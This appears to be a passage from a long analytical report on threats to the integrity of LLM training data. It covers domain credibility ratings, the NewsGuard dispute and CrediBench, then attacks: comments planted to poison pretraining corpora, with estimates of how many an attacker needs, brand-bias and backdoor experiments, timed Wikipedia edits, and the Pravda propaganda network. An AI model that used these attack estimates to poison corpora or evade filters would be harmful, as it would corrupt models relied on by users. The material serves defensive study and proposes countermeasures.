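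Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings covering 11,520 domains. Besides the two already mentioned, the sets came from the company Ad Fontes Media, academic researchers, professional fact-checkers and the Iffy index, a list of unreliable sites. They converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and calculated the correlation between each pair of sets. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would mean that two sets rise and fall exactly together and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

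The raters therefore broadly agree on which sites are better than others, but a single cut-off can produce very different results depending on whose scores are used. The fact-checkers scored 80% of their domains below 0.60, while Ad Fontes scored only 29% of its that low, partly because the two groups chose different sites to rate. Raters also disagree sharply about some individual sites. Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

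Agreement also doesn't prove that the ratings are right, since raters may share a bias. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any such bias would carry over into the aggregate score they built from the six sets. They first estimated each rater's missing scores from the existing ones (imputation), then used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination that captured the most variation, 68%. The published aggregate leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because of its licence terms. Judging by the sizes of the sets, at least 1,800 of the domains had no rating from anyone else, so their aggregate scores are based almost entirely on estimates.

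A score for a whole domain also hides differences between its pages. Lin and colleagues point out that low-rated sites often reprint accurate stories from news agencies such as the Associated Press. A corpus builder who dropped every page from those sites would also lose some accurate text.

### How few domains have a rating

The 11,520 domains in the aggregate are a tiny part of the web. The link graph in *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026), built from Common Crawl's November 2024 data, contains 50.7 million domains, or about 4,400 for every domain in the aggregate. Other public lists are no larger. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* also combines expert lists, and the largest of those lists covers 11,519 domains.

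US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Ferguson writes in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that NewsGuard rates more than 35,000 publishers. Even if each publisher had its own domain, fewer than one in 1,400 domains in the graph would be rated. Rated sites probably make up a larger share of the text, because news sites publish many pages.

Raters also concentrate on prominent sites. About three quarters of the domains that Lin and colleagues studied ranked in the top 10 million by an open version of PageRank. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* says that a rapid response team looks for new sites as spreaders of misinformation change domains. But the team follows emerging false claims, so it has little reason to notice a site that contains only trigger phrases and gibberish and has no human readers.

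### The dispute over NewsGuard

*A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reports that NewsGuard began offering its ratings to AI companies in machine-readable form in February 2023. The article complains that NewsGuard ranks Chinese propaganda above many American news sources. Another conservative critic, Vazquez (2023), calculated in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* that NewsGuard rated liberal outlets 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones.

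Biased raters could cause such a gap, but so could real differences in how the outlets check and correct their stories, and an average can't separate the two. Comparing raters helps a little, though NewsGuard allowed Lin and colleagues to publish only five example ratings. NewsGuard gave Fox News 0.57, in the middle of the other raters' scores, and Breitbart 0.50, near the top of theirs. It gave the New York Times 1.00, and of the four other raters who gave graded scores, only the fact-checkers scored it as high. These few scores, from 2022, don't suggest that NewsGuard was unusually harsh on conservative sites, but comparing raters can't reveal a bias they all share.

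The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) against the advertising agency Havas is based on competition law. It argues that the six largest agency groups, which handled 52% of US media billings in 2023, should have competed over how to keep clients' advertisements away from unsuitable sites. It alleges that they instead agreed on common standards for "misinformation", which reduced the advertising income of many conservative publishers. It also describes NewsGuard as one of several groups that encouraged advertisers to avoid such sites.

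In May 2025, the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records since 2018 about its ratings, methods and customers. NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages but sued in February 2026, arguing that the demand was retaliation for its journalism and violated the First and Fourth Amendments. It also objected to a merger condition that effectively barred the agency group Omnicom from using its services, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard describes its criteria as apolitical and points out that left-leaning sites complain about it too. According to NewsGuard, one of them, Consortium News, sued over its low rating, and a judge dismissed the case in March 2025.

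Ferguson replied that many other organisations had received similar demands, that his public criticism of NewsGuard reflected ordinary enforcement priorities, and that NewsGuard had not changed what it published. NewsGuard said complying had cost more than 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

In April 2026, the agencies Dentsu, Publicis and WPP settled with the FTC without admitting wrongdoing, UPI reported. The FTC then dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records because it no longer needed them. NewsGuard argued that the settlement made its position worse by keeping more agencies from buying its ratings. A federal judge refused a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and NewsGuard appealed. Havas settled later in the year and, according to the FTC, was the last of the six groups to come under such an order. Law360's *DC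 Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that by early October an appeals court panel had questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm to the company. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

A model developer who used these ratings to choose training text would probably face the same accusation of political bias, and would depend on a supplier that has lost much of its advertising market. The proceedings don't concern AI training and won't settle whether the ratings are accurate.

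### CrediBench: predicting scores for the rest of the web

If experts can rate only thousands of sites, a model might learn from their ratings to estimate scores for the others. CrediBench is the largest public dataset for this purpose. It contains eight monthly snapshots built from Common Crawl, and Kondrup and colleagues studied the three from October to December 2024. Each has more than 40 million domains, over a billion links between them, and text from up to six documents per domain.

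Their first task was to predict the aggregate expert scores of Lin and colleagues. Their second was to sort domains into reliable and unreliable, using 662,575 labelled domains from eight existing sources. Most of these labels, about 650,000 before duplicates were removed, came from phishing datasets, which list both legitimate sites and fake ones that steal passwords. Another 31,540 came from a list of malware sites. Only 4,818 came from misinformation lists and 3,935 from Wikipedia editors' lists of reliable and unreliable sources.

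In both tasks, the team trained the models on 60% of the labelled domains and kept 20% for the final test. An embedding model turned each site's text into a list of numbers. For the links, the team used a graph neural network, which repeatedly combines each site's numbers with those of its neighbours. In a separate comparison, this network usually worked best when it used sites up to three links away. Another small network combined the text and link numbers to predict the score. To include time, the team averaged each site's numbers over the three months.

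| Method (December 2024 snapshot) | Average error on expert scores |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the mean score | 0.167 |
| Language model given only the domain name | 0.162 |
| The same with web search | 0.158 |
| Simple link features, such as the number of links | 0.145 |
| Graph neural network, links only | 0.128 |
| Text only | 0.118 |
| Links and text | 0.111 |
| Links, text and time | 0.107 |

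The best model's average error is about a third lower than the error from always guessing the mean. Most of the improvement came from the text, and adding links and time reduced the error by only another 0.011. An error of 0.107 is about the difference between the aggregate scores of the New York Times (0.86) and the Guardian (0.75), so the predictions can be used to separate good sites from very bad ones but not to rank similar newspapers.

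Links added more in the second task. The best text-only model was 72.8% accurate on the December snapshot and the best link-only model 68.9%. Combining links and text raised accuracy to 83.6%, and adding time raised it to 85%. Always choosing the more common label would have given 53% accuracy.

### What the averages hide

The best model's largest error on the expert scores was 0.515, barely better than the 0.546 from always guessing the mean. An error of that size could lift Infowars, a conspiracy site with an aggregate score of 0.05, above Fox News at 0.53. The link-only network's largest error was 0.763. These were errors on ordinary sites that nobody had designed to fool the model, but an attacker could try many versions of a site and publish the one with the best score.

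With an accuracy of 85%, the model would also flag many good sites if applied to the whole web. If it were equally accurate on good and bad sites, and 1% of 50 million domains were bad, it would flag about 425,000 bad domains and 7.4 million good ones.

The label sources differ so much that "unreliable" has no single meaning. To test this, Kondrup and colleagues trained models on one kind of label at a time and tested each on all kinds together. Training on phishing labels gave 76.4% accuracy, close to the 77.4% from training on all labels in the same experiment. Training on misinformation labels gave 47.1% accuracy, worse than random guessing, and an F1 of 32.0, which is what a model would get by putting every domain in the same class.

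Because most of the test domains came from phishing lists, this result mainly shows that training a model to recognise misinformation doesn't enable it to recognise phishing. The 85% figure likewise mostly measures how well the model separates phishing and malware sites from legitimate ones. The paper doesn't report the model's accuracy on misinformation sites alone, which could be quite different. As with DNS reputation systems, none of the label sources is designed to identify poisoned training text.

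Link-based predictions also go out of date quickly. A link-only model trained on October data was 73.0% accurate in October but only 47.5% in November, while a model that also used text stayed at about 81%. Only 19% of the links in the three snapshots appeared in all three. Some of that turnover is real, but a link also disappears from the graph whenever the crawler skips the page that contains it.

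The team also removed domains with fewer than three links, because people rarely look for information on such sites and a smaller graph is easier to process. This is reasonable for a search tool, but it would often remove a new attacker site. If outgoing links count towards the three, the attacker could get the site into the graph just by linking to three well-known sites.

### A missing score is not a low score

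A domain may have no score because no expert has looked at it, because the crawler missed the pages that link to it, or because it has too few links. A language model may also decline to rate an unfamiliar site. In one CrediBench test, the model refused 330 of 1,722 requests without web search and 98 with it. A missing score is not evidence that a site is bad, since a village choir's website and an attacker's week-old domain can both be missing from every list. A TrustRank of zero is not evidence either, because it means only that the graph contains no path from a seed to the site.

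Treating unrated sites as unreliable would remove almost every domain in the crawl, but treating them as reliable is also risky. To compare the Iffy index of unreliable sites with the other ratings, Lin and colleagues scored every domain on the index 0 and every other domain 1. The conspiracy site whatdoesitmean.com was not on the index, so it got a 1, although the fact-checkers had given it 0 and Media Bias/Fact Check had given it 0.11. If unrated sites got the average score instead, a new attacker site would score the same as a typical rated news site.

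A model that reads only text can score any site that has enough text, but an attacker writes the text on their own site. A corpus builder does better to label unscored sites "unknown", as a separate value, and look for other evidence about them, such as domain age. The builder could also limit how many documents it accepts from each unscored domain, which would keep most small sites in the corpus but force an attacker to spread 250 poisoned documents over more domains.

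## Attacker text on trusted sites: comments and Wikipedia edits

Limits on unscored domains don't affect an attacker who posts on somebody else's well-scored domain. A newspaper may have a high PageRank, a good NewsGuard rating and a 30-year-old domain, but strangers write the comments under its articles. A site-wide score covers those comments as well as the newspaper's own articles.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted comments would end up in a training corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities: that a crawled page has a place where visitors can add text, that the added text survives extraction, and that the page then passes the corpus builder's filters.

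### From the comment box to the corpus

To estimate the first probability, the team searched the HTML of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot for traces of comment software and found them in 3.4%.

The researchers worked on stored copies of pages with comments, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites and their users. They replaced existing comments with their own text and ran the extractor used to build DCLM and Dolma 3 (a newer version of Dolma). The planted text, a question and answer averaging 37.5 words, survived extraction in 71.9% of cases. They also posted test comments on their own installation of WordPress, the most common software on the pages with comments, and the text survived extraction there too.

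The extracted pages then went through Dolma 3's filters: rules about form, an English-language filter, and a trained quality model. Together, these kept 5.5% of the pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Left from 100,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Planted comment survives extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the rules about form | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
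| Page passes the quality model | 47.1% | 134 |

The overall estimate is therefore about 0.13% of crawled pages. Graf and colleagues note that this exceeds Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). The comparison assumes an attacker who comments on every page that has comments, so the estimate describes how many pages are exposed rather than how many an attacker would be likely to reach.

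The filters score whole pages, and a 37-word comment under an 800-word article is less than 5% of the text. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments. Deduplication made no difference either, probably because it compared whole documents and each planted comment was under a different article.

In another test, the team had a language model write comments containing false claims and revise them over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback. The revisions did not significantly improve the comments' survival, which also suggests that the surrounding page matters more than the comment. One comment, which claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia, passed with a quality score about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

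### Why advertisements did not get through

Attackers can also use advertisements to put text on a respected site they don't own. In programmatic advertising, an automated auction fills a space on the page, and the publisher doesn't approve each advertisement. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million such spaces on 330,567 crawled pages and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93% of the spaces were empty placeholders, because the auction happens only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl doesn't run them.

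The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that did run the scripts. About three quarters of the spaces now held an advertisement in a separate frame, which text extraction from the main page doesn't reach. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, but the examples the team inspected were all Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, not text written by advertisers.

This result doesn't cover sponsored articles, which the team excluded because the publisher chooses or approves them. A sponsored article is part of the page's main text, so an extractor would normally keep it.

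### How many comments an attacker would need

If an attacker picked crawled pages at random and tried to comment on each, getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would take

250 / (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 190,000 pages.

Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker can easily find pages that do, and the first factor then drops out:

250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 pages.

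The smaller number better estimates the work an attacker would have to do, but it depends on several assumptions, some of which make the attack look harder than it is. For example, the English filter removes about 60% of the pages that reach it, but an attacker could comment only on English pages. If the other filters treated English pages like the rest, about 2,600 comments would then be enough.

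Other assumptions make it look too easy. A page with comments on it may not accept new ones from just anybody. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, had a form that let people post without an account. If only those pages counted, an attacker choosing at random would need to try about 820,000 pages instead of 190,000. (That count includes more pages than the entire sample behind the 3.4% figure, and the paper doesn't explain how the two fit together, so neither share is very firm.)

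Site owners also use spam filters and hold comments for approval, and neither defence is visible in a stored page. If these defences stopped nine out of ten comments, the attacker would need 63,000 attempts instead of 6,300. The team acknowledges that it may therefore have overestimated the attacker's opportunity.

HALFLIFE also starts with pages that are already in a crawl. A new comment can enter a corpus only if the crawler revisits the page after the attacker posts it. Thompson's overlap figures suggested that one crawl might cover roughly 3% of pages. At that rate, the attacker would have to post about 210,000 comments to get 6,300 into the next crawl. If the comments stayed up for ten crawls and the builder used all ten, about 24,000 would be enough. Crawlers return to some pages much more often than to others, so a well-informed attacker could get the same result with fewer comments.

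The target of 250 may also be wrong. Souly and colleagues used documents that averaged about 1,700 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment has only about 50. They also planted gibberish, whereas the comments in the HALFLIFE test were fluent. It is unclear whether 250 short comments would create a backdoor, or whether comments full of gibberish would get past moderators and filters as often as fluent ones.

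Graf and colleagues allow for a lower success rate than they measured and conclude that an attacker would need to target between 100,000 and a million pages, which they think automated commenting could reach. That seems plausible given how much comment spam the web already receives, but they did not test it on live sites or estimate the cost. They also used only one filtering pipeline, and large AI companies' crawlers may behave differently from Common Crawl's.

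### What the planted text did to models

To test whether text of this kind changes a model, the team trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3. They mixed in short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens.

They then tested the models on 20 questions per pair that were not in the training data. For each question, they compared the probability the model assigned to an answer favouring the planted brand with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models gave the answer favouring the planted brand the higher probability 52% to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to that rate, before and after instruction tuning.

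| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.001% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The poison clearly worked at every model size before tuning, but little of the effect remained in the two largest models afterward. With only 20 questions per pair, shifts of one to three points could easily be noise. In the 709-million-parameter model, for instance, the highest dose left a smaller shift than the lowest.

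These results come from text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a builder could filter out fairly easily. The team also tested the same text without any labels, which made it look more like an ordinary comment. This version worked about as well before tuning, but after tuning the shift in the largest model was −0.3 points, effectively zero. Larger models might lose the effect too, though a different kind of post-training could preserve more of it.

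The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the smallest dose, 0.001%, is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At the survival rate for pages with comments, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments to get that many into the corpus.

The amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share of the corpus, as it did in the backdoor experiments. The 150-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 1.3-billion-parameter model at 0.001% were trained on similar amounts of planted text, about 600,000 and 520,000 tokens, and shifted by 16.0 and 11.2 points before tuning. At 0.001%, the smaller model was trained on only about 60,000 planted tokens and shifted by 4.7 points. This is a rough comparison between single training set-ups, but it suggests that a very large corpus may offer less protection than you would expect from the percentages.

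### Removing comments or filtering them separately

Graf and colleagues propose that extractors either remove visitors' text or put it through separate filters from the main text. The builder has to do this while the HTML is still available, since the extracted text may not show where the article ends and the comments begin.

An extractor could remove comments from the crawled text of most sites. About 85% of the pages with comments use WordPress, whose themes usually put comments in a labelled part of the page. The extractor could also look for the traces of comment software that the researchers used to find the pages. It would still miss comments on sites with unusual templates, and attackers could look for those sites once they knew the extractor's rules.

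Removing comments would lose little text from news sites and blogs, but comments can contain corrections, practical advice and informal language that articles lack. On a forum, visitors' posts are the main text, so an extractor that removed them all would leave an empty page. The builder would need a different rule for forums, and the attacker could post there instead.

Filtering comments separately keeps more of the good text. A comment made of a trigger and gibberish would no longer be judged together with the 800 good words above it. The builder could also deduplicate comments individually, which would expose anyone who posted the same words on thousands of sites. However, a language model can phrase a claim in thousands of ways, and a fluent false claim would probably pass a quality filter. Filters designed for whole pages may also need adjustment, because many honest comments are too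 short to pass their length rules.

Some builders already have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. The team tested how this affects planted text, using pages that had passed all the filters:

| Planted text | Share of pages on which it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| A trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% |
| A trigger attached to a harmful answer | 6.7% |
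| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting would therefore be a strong defence against the backdoor in the 250-document result, since an attacker would need about 80 times as many documents. It offers little protection against false claims, because a faithful rewrite preserves the text's meaning. The harmful answers survived rewriting on 70% of pages, though their triggers usually did not.

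### Marking pages with open forms

Another proposal is to flag pages where people can post without an account, and give them less weight or check them more closely. Going by the shares above, these are about 0.8% of crawled pages (23% of 3.4%), so a builder could drop them all and lose little volume.

Removing pages flagged as having an open comment form would be a crude way to deal with a few sentences at the bottom of a page. It would remove a careful blogger's article because the blogger accepts comments from anyone, while a page that requires an account would keep its full weight even though attackers can open accounts too. The flag can also be out of date. If a site owner closed the comments before the crawler's visit, the page might have no form but still display earlier comments.

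The flag is more useful for deciding where to apply the other checks. A builder could keep the article, remove or separately filter the comments on flagged pages, and compare those pages with older snapshots, which Graf and colleagues also recommend. They did not train any models with these defences, so it isn't known how much the defences would weaken an attack or how much useful text they would remove.

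Site owners could stop planted comments earlier by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and moderating comments. WordPress is so common that a change to its default settings could affect most pages with comments. Corpus builders can't make that change, though, and an owner who has abandoned a blog is unlikely to install it.

### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia has more volunteers checking contributions than almost any other site, and corpus builders often repeat its text several times in training data. Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial data service of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, suggests this repetition to model makers. If the copy they use contains a bad edit, the model is trained on that edit several times too.

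Volunteers revert most Wikipedia vandalism within minutes, so a crawler that arrived at a random time would rarely see it. But Wikipedia asks people who want its text in bulk to download periodic snapshots instead of crawling the site. If an edit is online when the snapshot process copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even after a volunteer reverts it. Carlini and colleagues call timing an edit this way frontrunning.

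The researchers studied snapshots from 2022, when English Wikipedia produced two a month. The process copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace over nearly a day, so they could use earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. They also measured how long reversions had taken over 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, without editing any articles themselves, and found that about 32% took more than an hour.

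Combining the two measurements gives an estimate that well-timed malicious edits would have got into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. The estimate is conservative in some ways. It allows only one attempt per article and includes only edits that somebody eventually reverted, so it leaves out subtle falsehoods that nobody notices, which don't need any timing. But it also ignores bans on abusive accounts and limits on how fast people can edit. At a 6.5% success rate, an attacker would have to vandalise about 3,800 articles to get 250 bad versions into one snapshot, and Wikipedia's administrators would probably notice that.

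Of the 35 other language editions the team examined, 22 were more exposed than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of articles, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so an attacker can predict the timing more accurately. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because less other text is available.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't predict when each one will be copied. If vandalism takes an average of 2.5 hours to detect and the snapshot takes 24 hours, this would protect about 90% of articles. The second is to wait after copying the articles, then apply any corrections trusted editors have made since. On English Wikipedia, volunteers had reverted about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day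 delay would leave about a fifth as many bad edits as a five-minute delay.

The delay seems the better choice because it uses work volunteers already do. Both defences are weaker for articles that few people watch, and neither helps if a human reader sees nothing wrong with the edit.

### What Wikimedia has changed since

The researchers told Wikimedia about the problem before they published, and Wikimedia acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since changed how it produces snapshots, apparently for other reasons. In January 2026, it began publishing a new set of exports and stopped the mid-month snapshots, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in Phabricator, its public task tracker. An attacker therefore has one chance a month instead of two, but a bad edit also stays in the latest snapshot longer.

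Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* describes the new system, which exports text from central data tables instead of collecting it article by article. Wikimedia updates the table of current text daily. An article's position in the queue probably no longer determines which version is exported, so the old way of predicting when its text is captured would not work. But if the export uses the same daily update for every article, an attacker would need to learn only one time instead of one for each article.

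Wikimedia's engineers wanted a more reliable export system that would let them retire the old one, according to *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* on Wikimedia Phabricator. Their descriptions of the new system don't include a random order or a review period. There was no plan to remove one of the old files, which contains the current text of articles, according to a reply to a user on Phabricator. Anyone who trains on that file may still be exposed to the original timing attack, though only once a month.

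Wikimedia Enterprise also now supplies an estimate of how likely volunteers are to revert each new version of an article. In an example from its *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert*, the probability is 74%, and a cautious customer could wait for the next version before updating its data. The score predicts what editors will do, which is only an indirect sign of whether the text is true. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are Credibility Signals* explains that such signals are not judgements about accuracy.

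On some language editions, a program called Automoderator reverts edits that a similar model classifies as bad. This could help where volunteers are scarce, but someone has to set it up, and according to Wikimedia Phabricator, many smaller Wikipedias have very few active administrators or patrollers, who may lack the time or knowledge to do so. When a new multilingual model arrived in November 2025, Automoderator stopped working on the editions that already used it until an administrator switched it back on. Those editions had been warned in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Announce multilingual revert risk model for Automoderator at wikis already using Automoderator*.

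A corpus builder can apply its own review period without waiting for Wikimedia to add one, because the new exports include a file with every past version of every article. For each article, the builder could take the version that was online a week before the export, or an earlier one if someone reverted that version during the week. An attacker's edit would then have to survive a week of scrutiny instead of a few minutes. The text would be a week older, which hardly matters for most articles, but the builder would have to process a much larger file.

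### Trusting passages instead of sites

Wikipedia is unusual because its public history shows which account added a sentence, when, and whether other editors left it alone. A builder can therefore trust a sentence that has been in a busy article for five years more than one added yesterday, even though both have the same web address.

Ordinary crawled pages provide much less evidence, but a builder could still divide each page into passages and label each one as, for example, an article, comment or forum post. The site's reputation score would apply only to text by the site's own writers. Comments would count as text from an unknown source, whether they appeared on the New York Times site or a week-old blog, and even if the publisher's signature covered them.

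Most pipelines would have to change to record these roles, because they treat a page as one document with one address and one quality score. Existing corpora contain only the extracted text, so their makers would have to extract it again from the stored HTML. The extra work could be limited to pages where the software finds signs of visitors' text, which made up about 3.4% of the sample Graf and colleagues examined.

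A builder could also keep comments in the training text but not train the model to predict their tokens, so the model would see them only as context for whatever follows. This should weaken a backdoor whose trigger and gibberish are both inside one comment. It would also stop the model learning from good comments, and on forums it would exclude most of the text.

Dividing a page by its markup works only when the layout shows who wrote each part. A guest column, a sponsored article and a paragraph inserted by someone who has stolen an editor's password all look like the site's own writing. In these cases, the builder has to either rely on the publisher to check what it prints or compare the page with an older copy.

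## The Pravda network: mass-produced sites that may reach language models

An operator with enough automation can publish on hundreds of its own sites instead of relying on other people's sites to accept planted comments or edits. The Pravda network, a group of automated pro-Russian news sites, is the best-documented example, so it offers a real case for testing source signals.

The Pravda network became widely known through *Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French government agency that investigates foreign interference online. The agency identified 193 related sites. The largest group, of 147, goes back to 2013 and carried mostly harmless local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. Another 41 sites appeared in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, for Russian speakers in Ukraine. Five more started in 2023 for readers in Western countries, under names such as pravda-fr.com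 ("pravda" is Russian for "truth"). According to Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*, VIGINUM says that TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, manages the network.

The sites only republish material from other sources. Software copies posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, stories from Russian news agencies and announcements from local institutions, and translates them where necessary. One French article mistranslated the name of the former foreign minister Catherine Colonna as "The Column". In less than three months, the five Western sites published 152,464 articles.

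### Why researchers suspected a machine audience

A year later, the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) proposed that the network's main audience was machines rather than people. The group, which studies disinformation, counted 182 domains and subdomains. Many redirected to others, leaving 97 distinct sites. The group sampled ten of these for 48 hours each and estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles a year. The estimate is rough, since one site supplied over half of the sampled articles. It may also be too low, because the sample left out the US-focused site, which published 3,474 articles in two days.

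Hardly anyone seemed to read the Pravda network's sites. The US site had 955 visits in December 2024, and half of the network's Telegram channels had eight followers or fewer. The sites had no search function, and scrolling often failed. The American Sunlight Project concluded that the operators probably wanted to reach crawlers and, through them, large language models (LLMs), a practice it called "LLM grooming".

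The evidence for that motive is indirect. The American Sunlight Project also suggested that the operators might want to saturate the web, or to make claims more believable by repeating them in many places. The sites may be badly built simply because that was cheaper, and the network was already copying local news years before ChatGPT existed. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The quotation shows that Russian officials had heard the idea, but not that the network's managers had adopted it.

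### Retrieval and training

A page can influence a chatbot's answer through retrieval or training. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web after the user asks a question and reads the pages it finds. A page read this way has no lasting effect on the model, and the chatbot's operator can stop using it immediately by blocking the domain. A page in the training corpus slightly changes the model's parameters. Blocking the domain later doesn't undo that change, although further training may weaken it.

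A link in an answer is good evidence of retrieval. A false claim without a link could have come through retrieval or training, or from another source that made the same claim. Most tests of chatbots can't separate these possibilities. *Additional methodological details appendix for "LLMs grooming or data voids?"* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports that every chatbot in the audit could search the web and automatically determined when to do so.

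### What the chatbot audits found

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, as The Decoder reported. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of answers, gave no answer in 18%, and refuted the claims in the rest. An audit of 15 stories can't establish Sadeghi and Blachez's further claim that 3.6 million articles from 2024 "are now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems.

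*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result from April 2025. The researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

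All 34 citations came from prompts about obscure claims:

| Type of prompt | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Five adapted from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five matching very specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (13%) |
| Three on broad claims that the media had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. When a user asks about a widely debunked claim, a search returns plenty of fact-checks, but when the question contains a detail that only a Pravda site has mentioned, it returns that site. An auditor can therefore raise or lower the citation rate by including more or fewer obscure questions.

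They also criticise NewsGuard for using prompts designed to get around safety filters and for not publishing its full prompts or coding rules. But prompt choice probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 answers that supported a false claim had come from NewsGuard's five prompts, the rate for those prompts would have been 13%, well below 33%. The two teams also tested different sets of chatbots, several weeks apart, and may have judged borderline answers differently.

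The wording of a question, as well as its subject, affects how often chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sources. According to The Insider, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that chatbots cited Russian state media and other Kremlin-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased questions and 24% for manipulative ones. These figures cover many more sources than the Pravda network, which the chatbots rarely cited.

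Alyukov and colleagues treat data voids and grooming as rival explanations, and take the lack of citations on broad topics as evidence against grooming. But an operator could groom models by filling data voids. The French investigators had found that pravda-fr.com did not rank well on Google for general searches such as "France Ukraine", but could come top for narrow queries about current events. Publishing many articles on minor subjects is a good way to rank high in such searches, whether or not the operators were targeting chatbots. The audit does show that a typical user, who asks about well-covered subjects, was unlikely to encounter the network's claims.

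In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers had again found mainstream chatbots citing Russian sources. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) audited four open models that share a base model but have had further training for different language communities, asking them about ten contested wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. The Ukrainian-oriented model was the weakest at resisting Russian disinformation in Russian, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. The result suggests that the make-up of the training data matters more than a model's national label, but the audit doesn't trace any answer to a Pravda page. Neither audit updates the 33% or 5% figure, and companies have since replaced the models behind both figures.

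### From Common Crawl to a trained model

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl held about 40,000 pieces of English-language Pravda content by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The network makes its pages easy to crawl by listing them in a sitemap. By contrast, Common Crawl stored pages from several sites in Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, without their text, because the text appears only after a browser runs the page's scripts.

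Nobody appears to have published a count of Pravda pages in FineWeb, Dolma or any other open corpus after filtering. If the 40,000 pages passed FineWeb's filters at the average rate for crawled pages, about 3,500 would remain. English pages pass more often than average, so the number could be several times higher, but deduplication would remove some copies of articles that the network publishes on many subdomains. A researcher could replace this guess with a count by searching FineWeb's page addresses.

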